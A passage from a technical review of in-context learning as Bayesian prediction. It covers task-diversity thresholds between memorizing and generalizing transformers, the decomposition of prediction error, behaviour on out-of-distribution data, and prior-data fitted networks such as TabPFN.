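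The transformers matched the exact predictor at the very start of a sequence. Their divergence from it then peaked within a short context and fell steadily as evidence accumulated. Larger transformers quickly converged to similar performance on long contexts, but the early peak remained at every size. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that the networks memorize simple token statistics for the first few tokens. This stops working as the number of possible contexts grows, from 50 after one token to 125,000 after three. Training on sequences of random length, which puts more weight on short contexts, did not significantly improve performance.

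They measured these errors on 1,000 hidden Markov models left out of training, so some of the error could come from unfamiliar sources. This probably doesn't explain the peak, because leaving out one in twelve models changes the average only slightly while many models remain plausible. Feder and Urbanke saw a similar pattern with hidden encodings, where even eight-layer transformers had their largest errors partway through the sequence.

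Gagnon and colleagues propose spending more computation on ambiguous contexts by sampling. Their predictor draws $K$ possible sources from the posterior, makes a forecast for each and averages them:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s_i), \qquad s_i \sim P(s \mid x_{<t})$$

After one head from the two-coin mixture, each sample has an 80% chance of being the heads-heavy coin. Five samples might contain four heads-heavy coins, which gives the correct forecast of 0.68, or five, which gives 0.80. The typical error is 0.11 with five samples and 0.03 with fifty. Using more computation to draw samples therefore improves the forecast without retraining.

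Real data doesn't come with a list of sources to sample from, so Gagnon and colleagues represent each source by a summary of the trained transformer's activations on 100 tokens from that source. They fine-tune the transformer to predict with this summary as an extra input. They also train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples, to generate plausible summaries from a short context.

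This helped the smallest transformer. With five samples, its divergence from the exact predictor was about the same as that of an ordinary transformer with 6.3 million weights, and it kept falling with more samples. With the largest transformer, the sampling predictor did worse than the ordinary one for every number of samples. The diffusion model was as deep and wide as the largest transformer and also had an encoder, so using it with the small transformer greatly increased the total size. The experiment gives good evidence that ambiguous contexts are hard for transformers, but only weak evidence that the sampling predictor uses computation more efficiently.

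### What training can and cannot reduce

Even a perfect predictor makes errors when the context leaves the source uncertain. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate these errors from the network's own. In their setting, each sequence hides a function $f$ from one of several families, such as linear functions. The network sees $k$ noisy examples of inputs and outputs, then predicts the function's value at a new input. For a given context, its expected squared error is

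$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - M)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{(M - \bar f)^2}_{\text{gap to Bayes}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(f)}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

where $M$ is the network's output and $\bar f$ is the posterior mean. The variance does not involve the network at all.

For the two-coin mixture, the unknown value is the coin's bias. After one head, the posterior mean is 0.68 and the posterior variance is 0.058. If a network outputs 0.70, its expected squared error is this variance plus 0.0004. Perfect training would remove only the 0.0004. More flips reduce the average posterior variance, which is 0.090 before any flips, 0.058 after one and 0.042 after two.

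*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) restates the division for log loss, where it matches the optimality proof's split into KL divergence and entropy.

**The gap to Bayes.** Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound on the gap for a simplified transformer. It turns each example into $m$ features, averages these over the context with equal weights, and passes the average and the new input to a feed-forward network. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected gap is at most

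$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training sequences, $p$ is the number of examples in each, $d$ is the number of values in one example, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the exact forecast depends on the examples.

The first term is the error from having too few features to represent the exact predictor. More features reduce it but increase the second term, because the network has more to learn from the same data. With the best choice of $m$, the first two terms together shrink as $(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$. For the smoothest case, $\alpha = 1$, halving this part of the bound takes four times as much data when each example has two values, and 64 times as much when it has ten. The last term depends only on $N$, since a longer sequence adds evidence about one function but no new functions.

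Equal weights suit examples whose order carries no information, so they would not suit a Markov chain. Averaging also discards the number of examples, as it does in a statistical induction head, so a coin predictor of this kind would need the number of flips as an extra input. Wakayama and Suzuki have not extended the bound to standard attention, where the weights depend on the whole context.

Wakayama and Suzuki tested a standard transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. The gap generally shrank with more training sequences and with longer ones. A formula with both $pN$ and $N$ explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only $N$ or only $p$ explained 3% and 2%, respectively. The combined formula had an advantage because it has an extra parameter and the data came from varying both quantities. They treat the fit as support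 for the general form of the bound, not for its exact exponents.

A further theorem covers test inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training inputs. The increase in the gap is then at most proportional to the distance between the distributions of training and test contexts. The posterior variance depends only on the test data.

When a mixture contains several families of functions, part of the posterior variance comes from uncertainty about which family the function belongs to. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that this part shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and that the rest is at most the worst-case error of the best method designed for the true family alone. The number of examples needed to identify the family grows only logarithmically with the number of families. In their experiments, about three examples were often enough.

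The exponential rate depends on each new example lowering the likelihood of every wrong family, relative to the true one, by at least some fixed factor on average. Families that overlap may not meet this condition. Suppose a coin is either exactly fair or has a uniformly distributed bias, with equal prior probability. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the odds in favour of the fair coin are only 8 to 1, because a coin of unknown bias could also be nearly fair. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 flips, they are 80 to 1. The odds grow with the square root of the number of flips, and training the network better could not strengthen the evidence.

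## Training on a finite set of tasks

Developers often want a network to handle every source of some kind, but they can train it on only some of them. Suppose they draw 1,000 coins with uniformly distributed biases and train a network on fresh flips of those coins. The memorizing predictor is the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the 1,000 training coins, while the generalizing predictor is the one whose prior is the uniform distribution from which the coins were drawn. By the optimality theorem, the memorizing predictor has the lowest expected training loss.

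The memorizing predictor can do badly on a new coin. If the coin lands heads 95% of the time, for example, the two-coin predictor's forecast for heads levels off at 0.80. Its loss is then 0.14 bits per flip higher than that of a predictor that always forecasts 0.95. The generalizing predictor's extra loss per flip shrinks towards zero.

With enough training sources, networks often behave like the generalizing predictor, even though the memorizing one has a lower training loss. The theorem cannot explain this, so the cause must lie in how networks learn and what they can store.

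### Two formulas for linear regression

Most of the evidence comes from linear regression. A task is a vector $w$ of $d$ weights, and each example pairs a random input $x$ with the output $w \cdot x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The network reads several examples of one task and predicts the output for the next input. Before training, the researchers draw $M$ weight vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution, and every training sequence uses one of them. $M$ is called the task diversity.

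Training minimizes squared error, so the best output is the posterior mean, and both predictors multiply the next input by an estimate of $w$. The memorizing estimate is a sum of the training vectors, weighted by how well each one fits the examples so far:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Bigr)$$

The generalizing predictor starts from the Gaussian distribution instead. The logarithm of its posterior is, up to a constant,

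$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w \cdot x_j)^2 - \frac12\|w\|^2$$

This posterior is Gaussian, so its mean is also its peak. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the outputs. Statisticians call this ridge regression. The term $\sigma^2 I$ pulls the estimate towards zero, and its effect fades as examples accumulate.

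In a one-dimensional case, the noise variance is 0.25 and the two training tasks have slopes of 1 and −1. After one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.4$, the memorizing estimate of the slope is 0.92 and the ridge estimate is 0.32. If the true slope is 0.4, the memorizing estimate approaches 1 with more examples, while the ridge estimate approaches 0.4. If the true slope is 1, the memorizing predictor does better because it only has to determine the slope's sign.

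### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on this problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). They used eight dimensions, up to sixteen examples per sequence and a noise variance of 0.25. Weight vectors repeated across sequences, but every sequence had new inputs and noise. Their main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. They compared its outputs with both formulas, on the training tasks and on new tasks from the Gaussian distribution.

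With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it did better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks but worse on the training tasks. To test whether incomplete training caused this, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of sequences per task, using either larger batches or more training steps. The extra data moved the network away from ridge regression when there were $2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$ tasks, and closer to it when there were $2^{15}$ or more. The task-diversity threshold for this network is therefore between $2^{14}$ (16,384) and $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks.

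The memorizing predictor still has a large advantage on the training tasks at that point. At this noise level, sixteen examples carry about 22 bits of information about a Gaussian weight vector, which equals the generalizing predictor's total extra log loss from not knowing the vector. The memorizing predictor's extra loss is at most $\log_2 M$, or 15 bits for $2^{15}$ tasks, so its loss would be at least 7 bits lower per sequence. Storage alone doesn't rule out memorization, since the training vectors amount to 262,144 numbers and the network has roughly 1.6 million weights.

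The threshold depended on the network. A smaller network, with four layers and half the width, had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. It had about an eighth as many weights as the main network, and its threshold was about an eighth as high. But widening the main network did not raise its threshold, so the number of weights alone can't explain the difference. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

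The threshold also rose with the dimension of the tasks, to roughly $2^{15}$ in 16 dimensions and $2^{16}$ in 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible vectors, which grows exponentially with dimension. With about a million training tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression as the dimension increased, while the memorizing predictor moved further from it.

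Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour "non-Bayesian". They were responding to a proposal by Xie and colleagues that a pretrained model learns a prior over the tasks in its training data and uses the prompt to find the relevant one. A model that worked only this way could not solve a task very different from all its training tasks. "Non-Bayesian" here means only that the network departs from the posterior predictive of its training mixture, since ridge regression is itself a Bayesian predictor.

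They also checked whether the network had simply stored the training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each training vector in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better on new tasks than this smoothed predictor. They also trained networks on tasks drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Networks above the threshold matched the best predictor for the Laplace distribution, so these networks had learned something about the distribution behind the training tasks rather than defaulting to ridge regression.

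Simplified models of transformers also have a threshold. Lu and colleagues found that linear attention changes from memorizing to generalizing when the number of tasks equals the dimension. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) builds on this result and reports that the transition remains when the tasks have additional structure and does not depend on the test tasks. In eight dimensions, this threshold would be eight tasks, about 1/2,000 of the eight-layer transformer's threshold. Both thresholds grow roughly in proportion to the dimension, so the simplified model may correctly predict how the threshold scales with dimension, but not its size.

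Training on more tasks doesn't always make a learner worse on its training tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner with fixed features to one that learns its own. Increasing the number of training tasks improved both on new tasks, but it also made the fixed-feature learner less accurate on its training tasks. For the learner that learned its own features, the main effect was the improvement on new tasks.

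### Generalizing first and memorizing later

Below the threshold, the result depends on when training stops. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer transformers trained on the same kind of regression with a noise variance of 0.125. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorizing predictor. This is called transient generalization. With very few tasks, the networks memorized without generalizing first. Panwar and colleagues had noticed transient generalization earlier in regression, and Singh and colleagues had noticed it in classification.

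Networks with 362 or more tasks reached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended, and networks with 182 or 256 tasks ended in between. This threshold is about a hundredth of the one that Raventós and colleagues found for their main network. The two studies used networks of different depths and trained them differently. They also used different criteria: Carroll and colleagues looked at where training ended, whereas Raventós and colleagues looked at the direction in which more data moved the network. The threshold therefore depends on the network and its training as well as on the regression problem.

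*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces part of this pattern in a simplified setting. The test loss rose during training when there were few tasks and fell when there were many. The training loss fell steadily at every level of task diversity, so the difference would not be visible from the training loss alone.

Any explanation has to cover both why a network first learns the predictor with the higher training loss and why it later abandons it. Carroll and colleagues propose a trade-off between loss and complexity that changes over training. They borrow it from Bayesian inference over a network's weights. After $n$ training samples, the relative probability of the two solutions is approximately

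$$\log\frac{P(\text{ridge})}{P(\text{memorizing})} \approx (\lambda_{\text{mem}} - \lambda_{\text{ridge}})\log n - n\,(L_{\text{ridge}} - L_{\text{mem}})$$

Here $L$ is the loss of a solution and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient, roughly the number of parameters that must be set precisely. The loss term grows with $n$, but the complexity term grows only with $\log n$, so a simple solution can be favored at small $n$ and a more accurate one at larger $n$.

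For example, suppose memorizing lowers the loss by 0.01 per sample but has a coefficient 20 higher than ridge regression's. Memorizing then overtakes ridge regression after about 20,000 samples, or after about 250,000 if it lowers the loss by only 0.001. More training tasks make the two predictors more similar, which reduces the loss advantage of memorizing and delays the switch.

Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficient by measuring how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. For networks that ended up memorizing, it increased with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where transient generalization first appeared. Above 32 tasks, it unexpectedly stopped increasing, and they suspect that these networks had not fully memorized the tasks. The formula applies to Bayesian inference, so using it to describe gradient descent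 is an analogy. It implies that networks should always switch from ridge regression to memorization eventually, but networks trained above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the cause is limited capacity, too little training, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

### Predicting the mix of the two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, expressed the trade-off as a formula for a network's forecasts. They trained transformers in three settings, each with between 4 and 4,096 tasks.

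| Setting | A task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with its own mix of ball types | Averages the training urns, weighted by their fit to the balls seen | Adds one to the count of each ball type |
| Linear regression | A weight vector | Averages the training vectors, weighted by fit | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with a fixed label | Recalls the labels of similar training items | Copies the labels of similar items in the context |

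After a short initial period, the networks' forecasts in all three settings were close to a weighted average of the two predictors:

$$Q = p\,Q_{\text{mem}} + (1-p)\,Q_{\text{gen}}$$

Wurgaft and colleagues treat $p$ as the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor, given the training data. After an amount of training $N$, its odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\bigl(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\bigr)$$

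The first term is the evidence from training. $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and the exponent $1-\alpha$ accounts for networks learning less from each sample than an ideal learner would. The second term penalizes complexity. $K$ is the size of a compressed file containing the code for a predictor and any data it needs. Only the memorizing predictor's file grows with the number of training tasks, because it needs a table of all of them.

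The network switches from generalizing to memorizing when the two terms are equal. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the time to the switch is proportional to the square of the ratio of the complexity term to the loss advantage $\Delta L$. Doubling the complexity term and halving $\Delta L$ would then make the switch take 16 times as long.

The formula's only free parameters are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the networks' forecasts on 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity, and kept the other 20% for testing. The formula matched the networks closely on both parts. Over 72 sets of conditions, each with 11 training runs, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the regression forecasts. In the urn setting, its average rank correlation with the networks' forecasts was 0.97.

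They also derived predictions that they had not fitted directly, including that the time until a network switches to memorizing should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. It did in the urn setting, in runs of up to 10 million steps, although the last two observed switches departed from the predicted times. Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorized more and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty. This is consistent with the higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network.

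The formula fails in some conditions. It implies that a network trained for long enough should memorize completely whenever that lowers the loss, but networks trained at a constant learning rate levelled off before memorizing completely. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought them closer to the prediction. In regression, though, this worked after a learning-rate warmup of 500 steps but not after one of 5,000.

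Wurgaft and colleagues also say they have refuted the claim that more training above the threshold only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In their runs with many tasks, the network moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but it approached the memorizing predictor faster. This doesn't contradict the original measurement, because the distance to ridge regression still fell. The disagreement is over whether such a network would eventually move away from ridge regression, and these runs were too short to settle it.

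### A race between circuits and a storage limit

Gibson and colleagues examined the switch in their two-layer transformers trained on ten-symbol Markov chains. A predictor can memorize the training chains or generalize to new ones, and it can use either single-symbol frequencies or the transitions between neighbouring symbols. These choices give four Bayesian predictors, and the networks passed through them in an order that depended on the number of training chains.

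| Training chains | Order of predictors during training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Generalizing from frequencies, memorizing with frequencies, memorizing with transitions |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalizing from frequencies, generalizing from transitions, memorizing with transitions |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalizing from frequencies, generalizing from transitions |

The lower threshold depends on which of two circuits develops faster during training. The induction head that generalizes from transitions takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, whereas memorizing takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains influence over the forecast and receives larger weight updates, so a small lead tends to grow. At 94 chains, networks with different random starting weights either formed the induction head early or did not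 form it at all during the run.

Two interventions support this explanation. Gibson and colleagues made the network learn the induction head more slowly without changing what it could compute, and the lower threshold roughly doubled. They then sped up memorization by giving the last feed-forward layer the identity of the chain, and the threshold rose tenfold.

The upper threshold seems to come from limited storage. The delay between learning to generalize from transitions and starting to memorize grew steeply with the number of chains, and extrapolating the trend gives an infinite delay at about 7,000 chains. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains the networks had memorized, puts the threshold at about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that converts the task vector into a forecast cut the limit tenfold. Adding a layer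 to the part that encodes pairs of symbols hardly changed it.

A storage limit would explain why some networks never leave the generalizing solution, a question that Carroll and colleagues left open. It also differs from Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, under which a network eventually memorizes if doing so lowers the loss at all. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments with a small network and up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the time at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. With more tasks, the network kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, although the earlier trend implied that it should have started moving away before then. Quadrupling the training time did not move the threshold. This counts against simple undertraining, but a finite run cannot show that a network would never memorize.

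### Is the account still testable?

On this account, networks trained on few tasks are Bayesian with one prior, networks trained on many tasks are Bayesian with another, and networks trained on an intermediate number follow a weighted average. If researchers can explain any departure from one prior by choosing a different one, it is hard to see what result could be evidence against the account.

This objection is correct if the prior is unrestricted. If we can also choose the sources, every predictor is exactly Bayesian, because the prior can put all its weight on a single source with the predictor's own probabilities. Even if the sources must be coins, de Finetti's theorem gives a prior for any predictor whose forecasts define an infinite exchangeable sequence. In that case, being Bayesian for some prior means only that the probability the predictor assigns to a sequence of flips doesn't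 depend on their order.

The experiments restricted the prior, because the list of training tasks and the distribution they came from were fixed before training, and neither formula has any parameters to fit. The networks could have failed to match either formula, or matched ridge regression with the wrong amount of shrinkage. The Laplace experiment is the strongest evidence, since changing the distribution of tasks changed the learned predictor as expected under the Bayesian account.

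If the prior is fixed as the training mixture, the account is clearly false for networks above the threshold. Their predictions differ from those of the exact Bayesian predictor, and long training did not close the gap. Raventós and colleagues could show this only because they had specified the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They assume that networks are biased towards simple predictors and use training data inefficiently, and conclude that under these assumptions networks are approximately Bayesian. This is a different and weaker claim, and how much it explains depends on whether researchers can specify the assumptions in advance.

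The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues does this in part. An earlier method by Park and colleagues fits a separate weight for every combination of training time and task diversity, which would require more than 900 weights per set of conditions for much of this data. The newer formula has three parameters, so it has far less room to fit arbitrary results, and a poor formula could have failed on the held-out conditions. But those conditions came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they mostly test interpolation. Wurgaft and colleagues also knew about the threshold and transient generalization when they designed the formula. In three classification conditions, they multiplied the generalizing predictor's file size by five to get a good fit. They tested the formula only on sequences from training tasks, where memorizing and generalizing often give similar forecasts.

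The weighted average is also not Bayesian in the usual sense within a sequence. Suppose the only training coin has a bias of 0.8, and a network gives equal weight to that coin's forecast and the uniform-prior forecast at every step. The network gives HT a probability of 0.173 and TH a probability of 0.198. Its predictive distribution is therefore not exchangeable, and no prior over coins can produce these forecasts. A Bayesian predictor that started with equal weights on the two priors would update those weights after each flip and give both sequences a probability of 0.163. Researchers can test whether the order of flips changes the probability without knowing a network's prior, and similar tests are useful for language models.

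Different priors can also produce the same average prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example from two-dimensional regression in which one prior's predictive distribution has a single peak and the other's has two, but their means are the same. A comparison based on squared error cannot distinguish the two priors. Aswadi and colleagues instead inferred the networks' priors and posteriors from sequences the networks generated, and again found both the threshold and transient generalization. In regression with eight training tasks, however, the posterior they recovered for an unfamiliar prompt matched neither the memorizing posterior nor the generalizing one. They could not tell whether the network or the method caused the mismatch.

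Gibson and colleagues' first intervention is a harder test of the trade-off between loss and complexity. Slowing the induction head doubled the lower threshold without changing the predictors' losses or the size of their code. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could account for this only with new values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\gamma$. Wurgaft and colleagues fit these values to the forecasts of the networks they are explaining, so the formula cannot yet predict a network's threshold before training.

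## Predicting data that the training mixture did not contain

After training, a network may be given a sequence from a source outside its training mixture. How much we can infer from theory about its forecast depends on how probable the sequence is under that mixture. Suppose a network was trained on flips of coins that land heads 30% or 60% of the time and is then given flips of a fair coin. Either training coin could have produced the same flips, so we can still calculate the exact Bayesian predictor's forecast. If a sequence had little or no chance of occurring in training, the training loss hardly constrains the network's forecast.

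### When the true source is missing

Bayes' rule only compares the included sources with one another, so it cannot reject them all. If the data come from a distribution $q$, each observation changes the log posterior odds between sources $a$ and $b$ by an average of

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Bigl[\log_2 \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}\Bigr] = D(q\,\|\,b) - D(q\,\|\,a)$$

The posterior therefore concentrates on the source with the smallest KL divergence from the data. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) proves a general version of this result for independent observations.

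The 30% and 60% coins come from *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*. A fair coin's divergence is 0.126 bits from the 30% coin and 0.029 bits from the 60% coin, so the odds in favour of the 60% coin double about every ten flips. The table shows the exact forecasts when half the flips so far are heads.

| Flips so far | Posterior of the 60% coin | Next flip heads |
|---|---|---|
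| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.60 |

After ten flips, the forecast is almost exactly right because the posterior happens to balance the two wrong coins, but more evidence then makes it worse. For every sequence, the Bayesian predictor's total loss is still at most one bit above that of the better coin. But the 60% coin's loss remains 0.029 bits per flip higher than a fair coin's, no matter how many flips are observed. Feder and Urbanke measured the same kind of lasting regret when they shuffled the token labels of product sources.

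A predictor can also do well by averaging over training sources that did not produce the data. In *Bayes' Power*, transformers trained only on step functions made smooth predictions for points along a sloping line, because many different steps could have produced those points. Other transformers, trained on sine curves and straight lines, could predict a slightly sloped sine curve. The exact posterior predictive did the same in both cases.

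However, the posterior does not always give a good combination. Averaging a step up and a step down can produce a curve that rises and then falls, but when the data had this shape, the exact forecast was much too flat. Each step fits part of the data very badly and so gets little posterior weight. More data would not change this.

### Huszár's coins

The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár asks in a note, *A Research Question*, what a trained transformer does in this situation. His example has two equally likely sources, which produce one of two tokens with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and a test sequence in which that token makes up half the total. In terms of coins, each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin and each tail halves them. If $d$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the exact forecast of heads is

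$$\frac13 + \frac{1/3}{1 + 2^{-d}}$$

On the sequence HTHTHT, the predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2 before each head and 5/9 before each tail, so its loss alternates between 1 and 1.17 bits. The average is 1.085 bits per flip, as it is for every sequence with equal numbers of heads and tails. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 loses one bit per flip.

Huszár argues that the posterior will contract to a single source. Here the two sources are equally far from a fair coin, so the posterior can keep switching between them. But after 100 flips $|d|$ is typically around 10, which gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of one source. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the exact forecast is 0.666. A predictor that kept equal weights on the two coins would forecast 0.5 and do better. Huszár's point is that some other weighting of the sources may be more useful than the one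 Bayes' rule gives.

A network could use the better weighting with almost no increase in training loss. For example, it could follow the exact formula until flip 1,000 and then, if 45% to 55% of the flips were heads, forecast the observed share of heads instead. Fewer than one training sequence in $10^{13}$ would meet this condition. The change adds at most 0.082 bits to the expected loss on the next flip in those sequences, and so less than $10^{-14}$ bits when averaged over all training sequences. On a fair coin, it lowers the loss by about 0.08 bits per flip. After 100 flips, about 1% of training sequences have 45 to 55 heads, so training constrains the forecast for such sequences much more strongly.

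A network that made nonsensical predictions in those rare contexts, but never gave extreme probabilities, would have almost the same training loss as one that improved on Bayes' rule. Huszár therefore calls the behaviour in these contexts non-identifiable. It depends on the architecture and the training run. In Feder and Urbanke's test with a coin that changed bias, the transformer did better than the exact predictor.

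*Bayes' Power* gives examples of less reliable behaviour. In one experiment, 100 small networks learned to classify the inputs 0 and 1, and saw no other inputs. All of them were accurate on those two values, but their predictions in between varied widely with the random seed. Adding a little noise to the training inputs, so that they covered the gap, made the networks agree much more. (Soft prompts, which are input vectors that match no real token, also take a language model outside its training inputs.)

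Predictions can go wrong even when a context has nonzero probability under the training mixture. As a transformer trained on step functions received less and less likely datasets, its predictions moved away from the exact posterior predictive, which remained well defined throughout, and towards the value of the nearest data point.

### Families of functions left out of training

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) tested transformers on whole families of functions that were missing from training. Each function is a weighted sum of ten products of two inputs, and functions that use the same ten products form a family. Ten inputs give 55 possible products, such as $x_1x_2$ or $x_3^2$, and therefore about 29 billion families. Each transformer trained on a fixed set of between 10 and 5,000 families, with new values for the sum's weights in every sequence.

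Transformers trained on few families did poorly on unseen ones. As the number of training families grew, errors on unseen families fell to about those of least squares using all 55 products, and eventually to those of the lasso, a method that favours solutions with few non-zero weights. Meanwhile, errors on the training families rose until they equalled those on unseen families. For some numbers of training families, the generalization to unseen families was temporary. Experiments with families of Fourier series gave similar results.

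Panwar and colleagues describe this as a deviation from Bayesian prediction. The clearest evidence is the rising error on the training families, where the exact predictor would do better. Success on unseen families is harder to interpret because the outputs have no noise. Ten examples determine the weights for any one family, and an eleventh almost certainly rules out any wrong family. From then on, no training family fits data from an unseen family, so the exact predictor for the training mixture has no defined forecast to compare with the transformer's.

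The exact predictor for all 29 billion families required too much computation, so Panwar and colleagues used a transformer trained on all the families in its place. The transformers trained on many families came to behave like this one. The result shows that the transformers generalized similarly, but not how close any of them was to exact Bayesian prediction.

### Choosing the prior

The training text determines a language model's mixture, but a designer who generates the training data can choose the mixture. In 2021, Müller and colleagues proposed prior-data fitted networks, which train entirely on synthetic datasets and then make predictions on real ones. The training loop is the same as for coins, with tables in place of flips. A randomly drawn task, for example a neural network with random weights, generates a table in which each row has some features and a label. The network being trained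 reads some rows in full and predicts the hidden labels of the others from their features.

The trained network takes a real table with known labels as context, along with the features of a new row, and returns a distribution over the new row's label in a single pass, with no further training. Müller and colleagues used a transformer without position information, so the order of the known rows does not affect the prediction.

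The first test of the method used Gaussian processes, which are distributions over smooth functions with an exact formula for the posterior predictive. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. No exact formula was available when the smoothness and scale of the functions were also unknown. In that case, the network had a lower loss than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times as fast as either.

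For real data, the prior was a distribution over random neural networks with varying architectures. The test used 20 small classification datasets, with 30 labelled rows at a time. On average, the meta-trained network ranked above XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and its probabilities were better calibrated. The network finished the whole benchmark in 13 seconds on a graphics processor, while XGBoost took almost 21 hours, including its search for good settings.

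Real tables do not come from random neural networks, so a prior over such networks never contains the true source. A designer can only try to include sources that come close to it. The choice of prior also directly affects predictions when there is little data. Panwar and colleagues found that transformers trained on functions containing all frequencies equally were not biased toward any frequency. When low frequencies were more common in training, the transformers' predictions were biased toward low frequencies until the models were given enough examples.

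### TabPFN

TabPFN applies this method to tables on a larger scale. Its first version used a prior that mixed random neural networks with structural causal models, in which each variable is a random function of the variables that influence it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists the table sizes that successive versions support:

| Version | Rows | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
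| 2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 or 11 million |
| 2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 or 10 million |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 or 58 million |
| 3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Where there are two figures, the first is for the network that predicts categories and the second is for the network that predicts numbers. Version 3.5 uses one network for both.

The main benchmark is TabArena, which ranks methods by Elo rating on 51 datasets. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. In May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that a variant using extra computation at prediction time led every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 points. Competitors had narrowed the gap by September, when TabPFN-3.5 led TabFM by 84 points. It also led AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models, by 130 points and took a fifth of AutoGluon's time.

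In November, Kong (2026) reported in *Mitra-v2* that Amazon's network of this kind leads the single models on TabArena, and attributed this to a wider mix of synthetic training data. The prior is therefore still a major source of improvement.

Results are weaker when new rows differ systematically from the labelled ones. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tables in which the new rows come from a later period or from a group, such as a hospital, that is missing from the labelled data. Prior Labs ranks TabPFN-3.5 first overall on this benchmark, but carefully tuned ordinary neural networks still do better on grouped, temporal and very large tables. Table size explains part of this gap, because TabPFN-3.5 matches the best competitors on grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows.

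*TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) independently compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets and similarly found that pretrained tabular models performed best as a family. Tree-based methods and tuned neural networks remained competitive, and often did best when training or prediction had to use little compute.

### When more rows improve the predictions

The first TabPFN was trained on tables of up to about 1,000 rows, yet its predictions kept improving on longer ones. The optimality theorem doesn't explain this, because it doesn't cover contexts longer than those in training. Nagler instead treats the trained network as a fixed formula applied to a table and splits its error into variance, which depends on which rows happened to be in the table, and bias, which remains after averaging over all tables of the same size from the same source.

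A predictor can estimate the label at a point by averaging the labels of all rows within a fixed distance of it. With more rows, the variance of this average falls, but the average converges to the mean label over the neighbourhood, which generally differs from the value at the point itself. This bias disappears only if the neighbourhood shrinks as the table grows.

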